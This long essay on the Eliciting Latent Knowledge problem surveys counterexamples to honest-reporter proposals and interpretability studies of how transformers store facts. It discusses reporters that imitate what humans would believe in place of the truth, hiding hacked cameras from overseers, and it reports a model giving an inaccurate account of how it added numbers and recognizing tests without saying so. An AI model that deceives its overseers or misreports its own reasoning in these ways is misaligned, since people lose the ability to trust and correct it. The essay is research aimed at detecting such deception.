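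A reader can gain information on average and still be misled in the cases that ELK is about. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) uses a version of the measure that applies to single cases and can be negative. Suppose a reader gives a theft a probability of 10% before seeing the video and 5% after seeing the diamond in it. If a thief has in fact taken the diamond and hacked the camera, the video has supplied log₂(0.05/0.10) = −1 bit.

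### A budget for the reader

"What the model knows" has no fixed meaning until someone specifies how much computation the reader may use. A reader allowed too little may miss a fact that the predictor uses all the time, while a reader allowed too much may work out the answer itself, leading us to wrongly conclude that the predictor knew it.

The second danger has a parallel in an old argument by some philosophers that a waterfall could count as playing chess, given a suitable labelling of its states. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* replies that computing the labelling would almost certainly require solving the chess problem itself, so the water would contribute nothing. A translation can show that one computation does the work of another only if the translation is too weak to do that work alone. The same rule makes sense for reporters, though in practice it is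 difficult to choose the right limit on a probe's computation.

In ELK, Christiano and colleagues require the finished system to run in "similar time" to the original model, so the computation available to the reporter depends on how much the predictor uses. Suppose "similar" means at most 10% more. A predictor with 10¹³ nodes takes at least 10¹³ steps, which leaves 10¹² steps for the reporter. That is more than enough to factor 1591, since dividing by each prime in turn finds the factors in twelve tries. Decrypting a message by trying every possible 128-bit key would take around 10³⁸ attempts, which is far over the limit.

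The direct translator from the first table needs 10¹¹ steps, which would add only 1% to the computation used to run the predictor, so developers could easily run it. But the simulator needs even fewer steps. The counterexample shows that a penalty on computation may select the wrong reporter, though the right one may still be practical to run. Christiano and colleagues would ideally like the extra computation to grow more slowly than the computation used to train the original model. A translator that reads a constant fraction of the predictor for every training question wouldn't meet this stricter goal.

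There is some reason to expect translations of real knowledge to fit within the looser limit on computation. When a model knows a fact in ARC's informal sense, something in its computation tracks the fact. The predictor computes this within its own running time, so a reporter that recomputed it would at most roughly double the computation, and one that reused it would add much less. However, this covers only the computation needed to arrive at the fact in the predictor's terms. The reporter still has to find the relevant values and turn them into an answer about diamonds, and the argument doesn't limit how much computation that takes.

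## Knowledge with no fixed place in the computation

A reporter has to locate the predictor's values before it can turn them into an answer. Many of the proposals that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) received in its 2022 contest restrict which parts of the predictor's computation the reporter can use. The right restriction might rule out a human simulator, which needs the video, while still allowing a direct translator, which needs the intermediate results from which the predictor computed the video. ARC responded by describing predictors in which the answer to a question has no fixed place.

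### A list in order of discovery

The simplest restriction is to let the reporter use only a small, fixed set of activations for each question. This suits the Game of Life, where the cells around a location determine whether it contains a glider. But suppose the predictor keeps a list of sentences about the world in an internal language, and adds a sentence whenever it infers something. The sentence about the diamond might come 12th on one input and 4,000th on another, depending on what else the predictor inferred first. Any proposal that ties each question to a fixed set of activations would then fail, because the relevant sentence has no fixed location.

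The list alone wouldn't be a problem for a reporter that could search it. Christiano and colleagues consider a predictor that makes deductions in propositional logic, and still hope to train a direct translator that understands the meaning of the predictor's sentences. But a reporter that searches must choose what to read on each input, and a penalty on how much it reads can then favour the wrong answer. For example, a robber might hack the camera first and steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the reporter has read about the hack, it can predict that people will believe the diamond is safe, but it has to read further to find out whether they are right. If stopping early ever saves reading in training, training may produce a reporter that stops early.

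Another group of proposals gives each of many reporters a random subset of the activations, in the hope that some subsets allow translation but not simulation. This fails if the simulator needs far fewer activations than the translator. Suppose the translator needs 1,000 particular activations and the simulator needs ten others. For even one subset in a hundred to contain all 1,000, developers must keep each activation with a probability of about 99.5%. At that rate, the simulator's ten are also all kept more than 95% of the time.

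The lack of a fixed location also undermines prizewinner Abram Demski's proposal to test reporters by intervening on the predictor. Developers pick a hypothetical, such as "what if the door had been open?", and make the smallest change to the predictor's state that gets the reporter to answer that the door is open. They rerun the later computation, ask the reporter other questions, and have people judge whether the answers are consistent. If each answer depends on a few known variables, it is fairly clear what to change. Otherwise, a bad reporter can check one part of the computation for interference, decode the hypothetical from any it finds, and answer as a person would who had seen the video and been told to suppose that the door was open. The procedure selects a change to that part because the change is very small, and the resulting answers are all consistent.

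### One inserted word

Sam Marks won a prize for suggesting that the reporter should be continuous, meaning that its answers should change little when the world changes little. Suppose a robber puts up a screen in front of the camera, showing a film of the diamond, and then takes the diamond. The screen takes a second to go up on the first attempt and less time on each later one, until on the tenth it goes up between two frames of the video. A direct translator gives nearly the same answer for the ninth and tenth attempts, whereas a human simulator reports a theft on the first nine and a safe diamond on the tenth. A penalty on abrupt changes would seem to favour honesty.

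To apply the penalty, developers need to measure how much the world has changed, and the obvious measure is the distance between two states of the predictor. This measure fails when the state is a list of sentences. Inserting "not" into "the robber reached the pedestal" alters a tiny part of the state but reverses what happened, so the direct translator's answer flips. If the camera is hacked, the video may be the same either way, so the simulator's answer doesn't change and the penalty falls on the translator. Every proposal for a smooth reporter depends on the assumption that small changes in the predictor's state correspond to small changes in the world, which is false in this case.

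One could instead train the predictor to represent the world more smoothly, for example by requiring that its state change gradually over time. ARC doubts that a smooth representation always exists. Small changes in a ball's momentum can abruptly change where it is a few seconds later, so even a predictor that stores momentum as a number would sometimes need a translator whose answers change abruptly. ARC hasn't found a definition of continuity under which the translator is reliably more continuous than the simulator. This seems a real obstacle, because honest answers have to change abruptly when the facts do.

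### Two models in one predictor

A third group of proposals builds up long translations gradually. Developers train a series of predictors, each slightly more complex than the last, with a reporter for each. They penalise the difference between successive reporters instead of the length of the final one. A direct translator may be the simplest reporter for the first predictor, and updating it for each later predictor may take a smaller change than switching to simulation. ARC notes that machine learning researchers commonly have a similar hope, that a system trained to be honest early on will stay honest because doing so takes only small updates.

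Suppose the human simulator takes 2,000 bits and each new predictor adds 500 bits to the translator. After twenty steps the translator has grown to 10,000 bits, five times the length of the simulator. But switching wasn't worthwhile at any single step, because extending the translator took only 500 bits and the simulator would have taken 2,000.

In ARC's counterexample, a predictor acquires a second way of predicting. For example, a predictor that models the Game of Life as cells might begin to model it as gliders too, and average the two predictions. The glider model may start with a weight of only 1%, so the predictions barely change. But an honest reporter needs a new translator for the glider model, and if that takes 10,000 bits, adding a 2,000-bit human simulator for that model alone is shorter. The resulting reporter answers honestly or imitates people depending on which model holds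 the relevant knowledge. The counterexample defeats proposals that train a sequence of reporters, because they assume that a predictor has a single representation that changes gradually.

The builder can reply that a predictor with two models would benefit from translating between them. It could simulate most of the grid with gliders and convert them to cells where it needs more detail, and the reporter could perhaps reuse this translation. ARC answers that in its hard cases a translation is more complex than either model, so the predictor may gain more by using the same bits to improve the newer model, until that model replaces the old one. This argument is coherent, but it needs one more pessimistic assumption than the list of sentences does.

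### What ARC looks for before it says a model knows

If an answer can move around, or exist in two forms, it is harder to say that the predictor knows it. Christiano and colleagues spell out their informal signs of knowledge in a list of what would make a counterexample convincing. Let Z be the fact in question, A the answer the model gives, and A′ a better one. They look for a case in which:

- the question is unambiguously about Z, something in the real world, both on this input and in the relevant training examples
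- A and A′ are very different
- Z has observable effects, which people roughly understand
- the model understands how people talk about Z, and would answer correctly where people can work Z out for themselves
- the best prediction depends on Z
- some feature of the model's computation is robustly correlated with Z, and this correlation is causally responsible for a lower loss
- because of that same feature, the model's output on this input has a much lower loss than it would have if A were the better answer

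A case that meets all of these conditions is strong evidence of knowledge, though the builder may still argue that the model didn't really know. A model that fails some of them might still have the knowledge. Christiano and colleagues admit that they can't test the conditions in an arbitrary situation.

The sixth condition matters most. It doesn't specify a location, so knowledge can be spread over the whole computation as long as the predictor uses it. Suppose a predictor records a camera hack as an odd number of ones among 1,000 random-looking bits, and no hack as an even number. As with the odd-or-even concept discussed earlier, the fact can be read only from the whole set of bits. Whether the number of ones is odd is still a feature of the computation, and it correlates perfectly with the hack. If the predictor uses this feature to predict what the camera will show, flipping any one bit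 produces the wrong video and a higher loss, so the condition is met. The condition fails if no later step uses the feature, because the correlation then does nothing to lower the loss.

Suppose a hack makes the SmartVault's camera replay old footage, so that the video is the same whether or not the thief then takes the diamond. A predictor could predict the video exactly without working out where the diamond is, so under the last of ARC's conditions there would be no strong case that it knew. It would still need to represent the hack, because the camera would have shown the thief if the hack had failed. Christiano and colleagues say that the owners could reject bad plans just by asking whether the video shows what is really happening in the room.

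### Flint's attempts to find knowledge in a physical system

ARC's conditions require a model with a loss and a question to ask it. Flint (2021) wanted to do without both in *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge*, the first post in the sequence "The accumulation of knowledge". The sequence is about what it would mean, in terms of physics alone, for knowledge to build up in a region of a closed system, such as a shipping container full of animals and computers. Its practical aim is close to ELK's. If a robot vacuum has acquired a detailed understanding of human psychology, its owner would want to find out by examining its internals, since a deceptive machine's own reports are unreliable.

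Flint tries several definitions and rejects them all. Under the first, knowledge accumulates when part of a system looks more and more like the whole, as a ship's chart comes to look like a coastline. This definition fails because a chart stored in a computer's memory looks nothing like a coast.

Measuring knowledge by mutual information works for the stored chart, because mutual information is the same whatever code the computer uses. But by this measure, a rock orbiting the Earth also has vast knowledge of human affairs, since light from the Earth leaves tiny marks on its surface. One commenter accepted that the rock has this knowledge. Flint replied that the aim was to identify information that a machine is ready to act on.

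A later post in the sequence, *Knowledge is not just digital abstraction layers*, excludes the rock by counting only information in states like a computer's ones and zeros. Someone can use these states to predict the next one without tracking individual electrons. This definition fails on a computer that records everything its camera sees. The recorder has at least as much mutual information with its surroundings as a computer that turns the same footage into a model, because processing adds no new observations. Yet a vacuum with a model of human psychology is much more worrying than one with a hard drive full of video. Usable information, the measure discussed earlier, can increase when a computer builds a model, but it is defined relative to a chosen reader, and Flint didn't want to assume one.

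Flint (2021), in *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action*, therefore measures knowledge by its usefulness. In one example, a computer-driven go-kart sees a right turn ahead and plans for it. If someone froze the world and swapped in a left turn, the kart would perform worse than if it had been approaching a left turn all along. A simpler kart that drives straight until it bumps into a wall would perform equally well either way. The loss of performance after the swap measures how much the kart had learned about the turn. Adding a video recorder to the simple kart doesn't change this measure, which is the right result.

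The counterexample is a ship that charts a coast and then sinks before anyone uses the chart. No action depended on the chart, but it seems wrong to say the ship had no knowledge on board. Flint cares about this case because the owner of the vacuum would like to discover the vacuum's model of people *before* the vacuum acts on it. A commenter, Charlie Steiner, suggests we call the chart knowledge because we expect charts to be legible to someone. That seems right, but it makes the definition depend on a possible reader again.

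ARC's sixth condition combines correlation and use, two of the ideas Flint rejects separately. It doesn't count the rock's marks or the recorder's unused footage as knowledge, but the sunken chart is still a problem for it. If a predictor works out a fact that never improves its predictions, the condition isn't met, even though a reporter might be able to read the fact.

### The chess program and its queen

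Philosophers of mind draw a related distinction between explicit beliefs, which a mind stores as representations, and tacit ones, which it doesn't. Stephen Downes, in a note on the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, gives the example of the belief that there are fewer than 2,342,609 beers in the fridge. Hardly anyone has stored that sentence. A common explanation is that people derive it from a core belief, such as that there are a few beers. Schwitzgebel objects that nobody can say which beliefs are core, and that the distinction has no empirical support. This kind of tacit belief is mostly not a problem for a reporter, because deriving it takes little computation.

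Daniel Dennett gives a harder example, in which a designer of chess programs said of a rival program, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark helped predict how the program would play, but nothing in the program explicitly represented that thought. *Inexplicit Information* (Cummins, 1986) describes three ways this could happen.

In the first, the information is in the order of the steps. The program evaluates queen moves only after rejecting every move by a lesser piece, and it rejects too many of those early on because it overvalues aggression. Cummins also imagines a fault-finding system that checks the capacitors only after verifying the power supply. While it checks the capacitors, it has the information that the power supply works, although its memory contains no such statement. By ARC's sixth condition, this could well count as knowledge, because the current instruction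 correlates with the state of the power supply and helps the system find the right fault. But a reporter that read only the stored values would miss it.

In the second case, the information is partly in the surroundings. The program has poor tactics for controlling the centre of the board, and good opponents exploit them to draw out its queen. Cummins compares this to directions such as "two lefts, a right", which lead to his house without stating where it is. The directions would stay the same if he moved, so nothing in them tracks his address. A predictor could similarly rely on something that was true throughout training, such as every vault having a working alarm. If an alarm then broke, the predictor might contain nothing about it for a reporter to read, and it would be fair to say that the predictor didn't know.

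In the third case, the program contains an instruction to bring out the queen early and executes it. Cummins denies that this is a belief, just as a rubber band that stretches when pulled doesn't believe that it should stretch. He thinks a belief must at least be a representation that the system can use as a premise in reasoning and revise in response to evidence. This is stricter than ARC's sixth condition, which would accept a feature that the model can use only for one narrow part of prediction. ELK needs the looser standard because a fact the predictor uses only to generate the video could still be the one that reveals a theft.

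In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argue that everyday talk of belief makes an even stronger assumption, which they call propositional modularity. It assumes that beliefs are separate states, each with its own meaning and effects, and that a person can gain or lose one at a time. For example, Henry may wake from a nap having forgotten only that his car keys are in the refrigerator. They claim that if certain network models of memory are correct, no such states exist. They don't argue that the models are correct, and they point out that anyone sure that beliefs exist can treat the argument as a case against the models.

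ELK doesn't depend on the outcome in the same way. A network without separate beliefs could still meet ARC's conditions, as the predictor with 1,000 bits does. A reporter that read the network's whole state could still answer honestly. Demski's proposal would be affected more, because it needs to change one answer in the predictor without changing unrelated ones.

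## How trained networks store facts and carry out procedures

The list of sentences and the 1,000 random-looking bits are thought experiments, but researchers have also looked for facts and procedures in real language models, most of which are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and holds a set of activations for each one, which its layers update in turn. Attention layers copy information from one token's position to another. Between them are MLP layers, which process each position separately using thousands of simple units called neurons.

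### More features than dimensions

Most neurons in language models respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions to store them in. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrates this in a very small network, which *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) analyses further. The network squeezes n feature values x into m activations h, where m is smaller than n, and then tries to recover them as y:

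- h = Wx
- y = max(0, Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction that stores one feature. When these directions are all at right angles, a reader can measure one feature without picking up any of the others. At most m directions can be at right angles to each other, so if the network represents more than m features, some directions have to overlap.

Suppose there are three features and two activations, with b set to zero. The network can store the features as three arrows in a plane, 120° apart. If only the first feature is on, the readings are 1, −½ and −½, and setting the negative readings to zero gives the right answer. If the first two are both on, each reads ½ instead of 1. So the scheme works well when few features are on at once, which is plausible for language, since most facts are irrelevant to most sentences.

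For a reporter, this is a mild kind of scattering. The feature has no neuron of its own, but it has a fixed direction, so a linear probe can read it with some interference. The computation is harder to follow. *Toy Models of Superposition* also shows that, in some limited cases, a network can compute with features while they overlap. A neuron may then take part in many unrelated computations, and an observer may be able to read a result but not the process that produced it.

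### Looking up an athlete's sport

A team at Google DeepMind encountered this difference in 2023. It gave Pythia 2.8B, a model with 2.8 billion parameters, prompts such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" for 1,500 athletes in baseball, basketball and American football. There are many Michaels and many Jordans, so the model has to combine the two names to find the sport.

The team disabled parts of the model to narrow the lookup down to a few steps. Two attention layers bring the first name to the position of the surname. Five MLP layers then process the pair, and a linear probe can read the sport from the result. Later attention layers copy the sport to the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer.

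The team couldn't work out what the five MLP layers do. Probes for an athlete's sport became steadily more accurate through the earlier layers. This counted against the hypothesis that those layers turn each name into an arbitrary code for the later ones to look up, because an arbitrary code would contain no information about sport. The team also couldn't assign the lookup to particular neurons or to a single layer, and gave up after six or seven person-months. It suspects that there may be little to find. Nothing about Tim Duncan's name implies basketball, so the model has to memorise each athlete separately, and memorising needs no meaningful intermediate steps.

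A reporter could do without those steps, because the athlete's sport is easy to read from the layers' output. The team recommends treating the layers as a black box and studying how the rest of the model uses their results. But a probe finds only what someone has trained it to look for, so researchers can't be sure they have found every fact the layers supply about an athlete.

### Tracing a fact and changing it

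If a fact has a location in a network, changing the network there should change the fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts stored in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. They located the facts by causal tracing. For example, the model completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle" at a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the tokens for "Space Needle" cuts this to 0.001. The researchers then restore the original activations one place at a time, and the fact seems to be stored in the places where this recovers most of the probability.

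They also edited the facts with ROME, which alters the weights of one MLP layer so that the model gives a new, false answer. Edits did not work better where tracing had located the fact. The correlation between tracing results and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6 and close to zero in most layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well edits worked, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

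These percentages sound more dramatic than they are, because the average edit achieved over 96% of the largest possible change at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. It is more troubling that editing almost any layer can change the model's answer. An edit may add a new association that overrides the original without removing it. This is a problem for Demski's proposal to test reporters by altering the predictor's state, since an alteration that changes the answer may leave the stored fact unchanged.

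### Sums without an algorithm

A model has to memorise which sport each athlete plays, but it could learn a general method for arithmetic. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, looked for such a method in four language models and instead found a "bag of heuristics". When Llama3-8B works out 226 − 68, for example, one neuron is active because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to different patterns, such as the first number being even. Each adds a little to the score of 158, and together they make it the model's answer.

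About 200 neurons in each of the later layers, or 1.5% of the total, were enough to do each type of sum. The researchers could match 91% of these neurons to a simple rule. Disabling all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the sums that rule applied to from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. Other rules still supported the right answer, so accuracy didn't collapse.

From layer 16 onwards, a probe could read the answer from the activations. So the number 158 can be located there even though many separate rules produce it, but a question about the method, such as whether the model borrowed a ten, may have no answer. These models read a number like 226 as a single token, which makes it hard to work digit by digit. Nikankin and colleagues caution that models that read digits separately might do arithmetic differently.

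Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found something similar in Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. To add 36 and 59, the model works out in parallel that the sum is near 92 and that it ends in 5, then combines these to get 95. But when the researchers asked how it got the answer, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. They suggest that it learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add by a separate process.

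The reply describes how a person would do the sum, so it is what a human simulator would give. ARC's third condition also requires that the model knew better, which is less clear. A system can carry out a method without representing which method it is, just as Cummins's chess program can execute an instruction without believing anything about it.

### Orbits without forces

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network that predicts well must have learned the laws behind what it predicts. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting a sun. Its predictions for new solar systems were nearly perfect, with an R² (the share of variation explained) above 0.9999.

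They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet. Under Newton's law, this force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies and r is the distance between them. A network that already used forces should need only a few examples, but its predictions were poor. A program that searches for formulas found a different law in each of five samples of solar systems, including one that made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)).

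This test was partly unfair. A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier sun, so a network that sees only positions can hardly work out the mass, which it needs to calculate the force. But that doesn't explain why three of the five formulas leave out distance. The network also failed a broader test, in which Vafa and colleagues trained it on 100 small datasets based on the planets' true masses, positions and velocities. It often gave similar outputs for very different states and different outputs for similar ones.

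They found a related pattern in the board game Othello, where networks trained to predict moves and then to reconstruct the board often misplaced pieces but still got the set of legal moves exactly right. Probes can read the board from such networks, but predicting legal moves doesn't require every detail of it.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced much of the trouble with orbits to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token, so the network had to learn from scratch which bins were neighbours. It learned this only roughly, so it lacked the accurate distances needed to calculate gravity. In the best map Liu and colleagues could extract from it, a circular orbit broke up into four blurred clouds.

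Liu and colleagues made three changes. They entered positions as continuous numbers, added noise to the training inputs so that the network would tolerate small errors, and limited how many past positions it could use. The network fitted ellipses, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler did, when it had a long history of positions, but it represented Newtonian forces when it had only the last few. A small design choice can therefore determine whether a concept appears in a network.

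Suppose someone uses the Keplerian network to answer a question about gravity. If a is half the length of the ellipse and T is the time the planet takes to complete an orbit, the planet's acceleration at distance r from the sun is 4π²a³/(T²r²). A reporter could read a, T and r from the network and calculate the acceleration, but the formula would come from the reporter, because the network encodes only the orbit.

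### One skull, two networks

Kumar, Clune and colleagues suspect that many networks produce good outputs from badly organised parts. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), they compare two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each takes a pixel's position and outputs its colour. One came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. The researchers trained the other by gradient descent to copy the first network's picture.

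The pictures look identical, but the Picbreeder network becomes symmetrical in its early layers and uses the same information for both halves of the face. Changing one of its weights may open the mouth or close an eye. The trained copy has no symmetrical representation until its final layer, and changing any of its weights distorts the picture. Kumar and colleagues call this a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because separate parts do the same job, and entangled because changing one thing disturbs others.

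They see signs of this in larger models too. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but counted 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese as ten animals every time. If a predictor had one mechanism for diamonds in ordinary videos and another for diamonds behind hacked cameras, a reporter trained on the first could fail on the second. Each extra copy of a concept would also make the translation longer.

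The evidence for the hypothesis is weak. The copied skull network had to learn only one picture, so its training did little to favour organising knowledge for reuse. A handful of GPT-3 trials can't show whether the model had two ways of counting or one unreliable way. Kumar and colleagues present their work as a position paper and describe its setting as a toy domain.

Lindsey and colleagues found a clear case of reuse in a much bigger model. A feature that helps Claude 3.5 Haiku add 36 and 59 responds to a pair of numbers, one ending in 6 and the other in 9. It is also active in tables of astronomical measurements and in academic citations. In one citation, the model has to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which it can do by adding 36 to 1959. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

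### Intermediate steps that researchers can find

To find such features, Lindsey and colleagues used a method from their companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*. They trained a replacement for the model's MLP layers that uses 30 million features, of which only a few are active at a time. For a given prompt, they then drew a graph of which features affect which others, and labeled the features by looking at the texts that activate them.

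The standard example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The graph shows features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". To test this, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated ones for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". The model also used a more direct route from Dallas to Austin alongside the two-step one.

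A medical example is closer to ELK. Researchers described a pregnant patient with high blood pressure and other symptoms, and asked the model which other symptom to check for. It suggested visual disturbances. Features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active, so the researchers could read the diagnosis from the model's features even though neither the prompt nor the answer named it. The diagnosis also affected the answer. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model suggested loss of appetite, a symptom of another possible diagnosis, instead.

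Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The replacement doesn't reproduce the original activations exactly, so they add error terms, which nobody can interpret, to make up the difference. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains that these errors are specific to one input, so the corrected replacement matches the original model only on that input. The graphs also take the attention patterns as given, without explaining them. Lindsey and colleagues warn that the method could easily miss computation that matters for safety.

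Later work has filled some of these gaps. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) added explanations of attention patterns. According to Neuronpedia, a site for interpretability tools, the research group OpenMOSS has also extended circuit tracing to attention, and people can now use its method to redraw the Dallas graph for a small open model, Qwen3-1.7B.

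Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that ordinary neurons can be more useful than superposition would lead one to expect. They studied how Llama 3.1 8B chooses between singular and plural verbs, as in "the parent is" and "the parents are". Around 100 neurons were enough to control the choice, and around 200 reproduced the model's behaviour almost perfectly. The researchers also found small groups of neurons for the steps from city to state to capital. Using the model's own neurons avoids the errors that come from an imperfect dictionary of features.

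It is less clear how often models reason in such steps. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey, describes evidence that early layers find the intermediate item, such as Texas, and later layers use it. But *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) points out that a model might instead encode both steps as a single relation, such as "capital of the state containing". According to *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), a model can also store both facts and still fail to combine them, because its upper layers specialise in converting representations and can't do the second step. A reporter that read both facts and combined them would then reach a conclusion the model had not.

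Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026, introduces a "lens" that measures how a small change in a layer's activations affects what the model is likely to output, immediately or later, averaged over 1,000 prompts. The lens produces a ranked list of words that the activations make the model more likely to output. In tests of Anthropic's models, the lists included "fake" and "fictional" when a model seemed to recognise that it was being tested, even if its output hadn't mentioned this.

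When the researchers suppressed the representations behind these words, the model still produced fluent text and made many inferences automatically, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. This is encouraging for ELK because it suggests that models do some of their most complex reasoning with concepts that people have words for. However, most of the model's features are not among these representations, and the basic lens covers only concepts that a single token can express. A list of words also doesn't show how the words relate, so "fake" and "diamond" might appear together whether or not the diamond is what's fake.

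### What a bag of heuristics leaves to elicit

The facts that researchers can read most reliably are intermediate results that later parts of the network use, such as an athlete's sport, the state containing Dallas or an unspoken diagnosis. This is plausibly because, when many parts of a network use a result, it is efficient to store it once in a form they can all use. A fact used for only one narrow prediction doesn't need to be stored in a common form, and the fact that would reveal a theft might be used this narrowly.

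None of these studies found a fact as well hidden as the camera hack in the 1,000 random-looking bits. This is only weak evidence that such cases don't occur, because linear probes and sparse features would miss them. The studies suggest that the messy kind of mismatch is realistic, since networks use overlapping rules and parallel routes even to add two-digit numbers.

A model that relies on heuristics may still have knowledge to elicit, depending on what the heuristics track together. Suppose a predictor has one rule for unplugged cameras and another for cameras that replay old footage, but no single feature for tampering. If the two rules cover most kinds of tampering and improve the predictions, their combined activity meets ARC's sixth condition, and a reporter could learn to read it. This is similar to subtraction, where many partial rules produce one readable answer.

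Suppose the predictor has only learned that a picture that has been still for a while usually stays still. It may correctly predict a steady picture of the diamond after a thief has hacked the camera, but nothing in it distinguishes the hack from an ordinary night. The predictor doesn't represent the theft, so even a perfect reporter couldn't reveal it. ELK would not protect the owners in this case. They would need a predictor that represented more of what happens in the vault.

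## Questions that human concepts do not settle

Some questions about the vault would have no clear answer even if the predictor represented everything in it. *Implications of automated ontology identification*, a response to the ARC report, gives the example of a plan that grinds the diamond to dust and leaves the dust in the vault. The predictor may represent the location of every grain, but "Is the diamond in the vault?" has no clear answer, because people have never had to decide whether the dust still counts as the diamond. It is therefore unclear what the right translation would be, whereas in the earlier hard cases there was a right translation, but it was long, slow to run or difficult to find.

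### Four border cases

Christiano and colleagues think ELK research should mostly ignore such questions, but they work through four cases to explain what they would want from a reporter.

Suppose tiny machines have got into Bob's brain. Alice asks him to pick a random number between 1 and 10, and he says 7 because the machines altered the electrical field in one of his neurons. If asked why Bob said 7, the reporter may answer "it was random". People have no better explanation for such choices in a normal brain, where they treat the detailed chemistry of neurons as noise, and the reporter may treat the machines the same way. But suppose Alice asks for the capital of France and Bob says "Paris". People explain this by saying that he knows the answer and is inclined to give it honestly. If a machine has replaced that part of his brain and works out the answer for him, the claim that he said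 "Paris" because he learned it in school is plainly false. The reporter may leave out causes that people have no model of, but it may not give an ordinary cause that played no part.

Another case involves a predictor that represents the world as constantly changing fields, so nothing in its ontology stays the same from one minute to the next. If someone asks whether a chair is the one they were sitting on a minute ago, the reporter should still say yes, because people explain why the chair looks the same at 7:06 as it did at 7:05 by saying it is the same chair. But if somebody secretly swapped it for a lookalike, the explanation is that they chose the replacement to match. If somebody instead replaced it one tiny piece at a time during that minute, people could argue about whether it is the same chair. Christiano and colleagues don't need the reporter to settle that argument, only to avoid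 saying that the chair looks the same because nothing has happened to it.

In the third case, people believe that miasma, a kind of bad air, causes flu, while the predictor represents viruses. The reporter doesn't have to teach them about germs. If ten people fall ill after a party, and miasma is people's only explanation for such clusters, the reporter should say that miasma was present, since something real causes the clusters and "miasma" is their word for it. If a poisoner made the guests ill, the reporter should say there was no miasma, even though the pattern of illness looks the same. Christiano and colleagues admit that the boundaries are fuzzier here. The lenient answer can also mislead, since someone who hears that there was miasma may drain a swamp when washing hands would do more good.

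In a final example, an AI assembles a strawberry on a plate from atoms. It isn't clear which patterns of atoms count as a strawberry, so Christiano and colleagues don't need a correct answer to "Is that really a strawberry?" They do want an honest answer about why it looks like one. A picked strawberry looks that way because it grew on a strawberry plant. The assembled one has no such explanation in human terms, so the reporter should say that the atoms came together by chance, or that something beyond human understanding happened.

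### Vague, mistaken and divided concepts

"Chair" and "strawberry" have vague boundaries. A chair with one new screw is the same chair, and most people would say that a chair with all new parts is a different one, but no single replacement turns it into a different chair. In between, a reporter can describe how much of the chair is new, but there is no further fact about whether it is the same chair for the reporter to extract from the predictor.

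"Miasma" has a different defect, because it belongs to a false theory. So does "phlogiston", the substance that many eighteenth-century chemists thought burning things gave off. They thought a candle went out in a sealed jar because the air had become full of phlogiston. In fact, the flame had used up too much of the oxygen. Suppose one of these chemists asks whether the air in a jar is full of phlogiston. Strictly, the answer is no for every jar, because there is no phlogiston. But this answer loses the chemist's correct distinction between jars in which a candle will burn and jars in which it won't. A lenient answer keeps the distinction but implies that the false theory is true. Which answer is better depends on what the chemist wants to do with it, not on anything in the predictor.

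A concept can also come apart into several. In Newton's physics, an object's mass is the same for every observer, and its momentum is its mass times its velocity. In Einstein's physics, no single quantity does both. If m is the object's rest mass, v its speed and c the speed of light, then:

- relativistic mass: M = m / √(1 − v²/c²)
- momentum: p = Mv

Rest mass is the same for every observer, but multiplying it by velocity gives too little momentum at high speeds. Relativistic mass gives the right momentum, but observers moving at different speeds disagree about its value. It also doesn't fully replace Newton's mass because, as the physics blog Of Particular Significance points out, Newton's formula p = Mv survives in Einstein's theory but F = Ma doesn't hold in general.

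The philosopher Hartry Field argued in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973) that there is sometimes no answer to which quantity a scientific term refers to. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of his view, "mass", as Newtonians used it, doesn't determinately refer to either quantity and should be seen as partially referring to both. Philosophers call this partial denotation.

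Partial denotation suggests that a reporter should work out the answer under each reading and commit only where the answers agree. For example, an object with a rest mass of 3 kg moving at 80% of the speed of light has a relativistic mass of 3/√(1 − 0.8²) = 5 kg.

| A Newtonian's question | Using rest mass | Using relativistic mass | Reporter's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is its mass more than 2 kg? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
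| Is its mass more than 4 kg? | No | Yes | The concept doesn't settle it |
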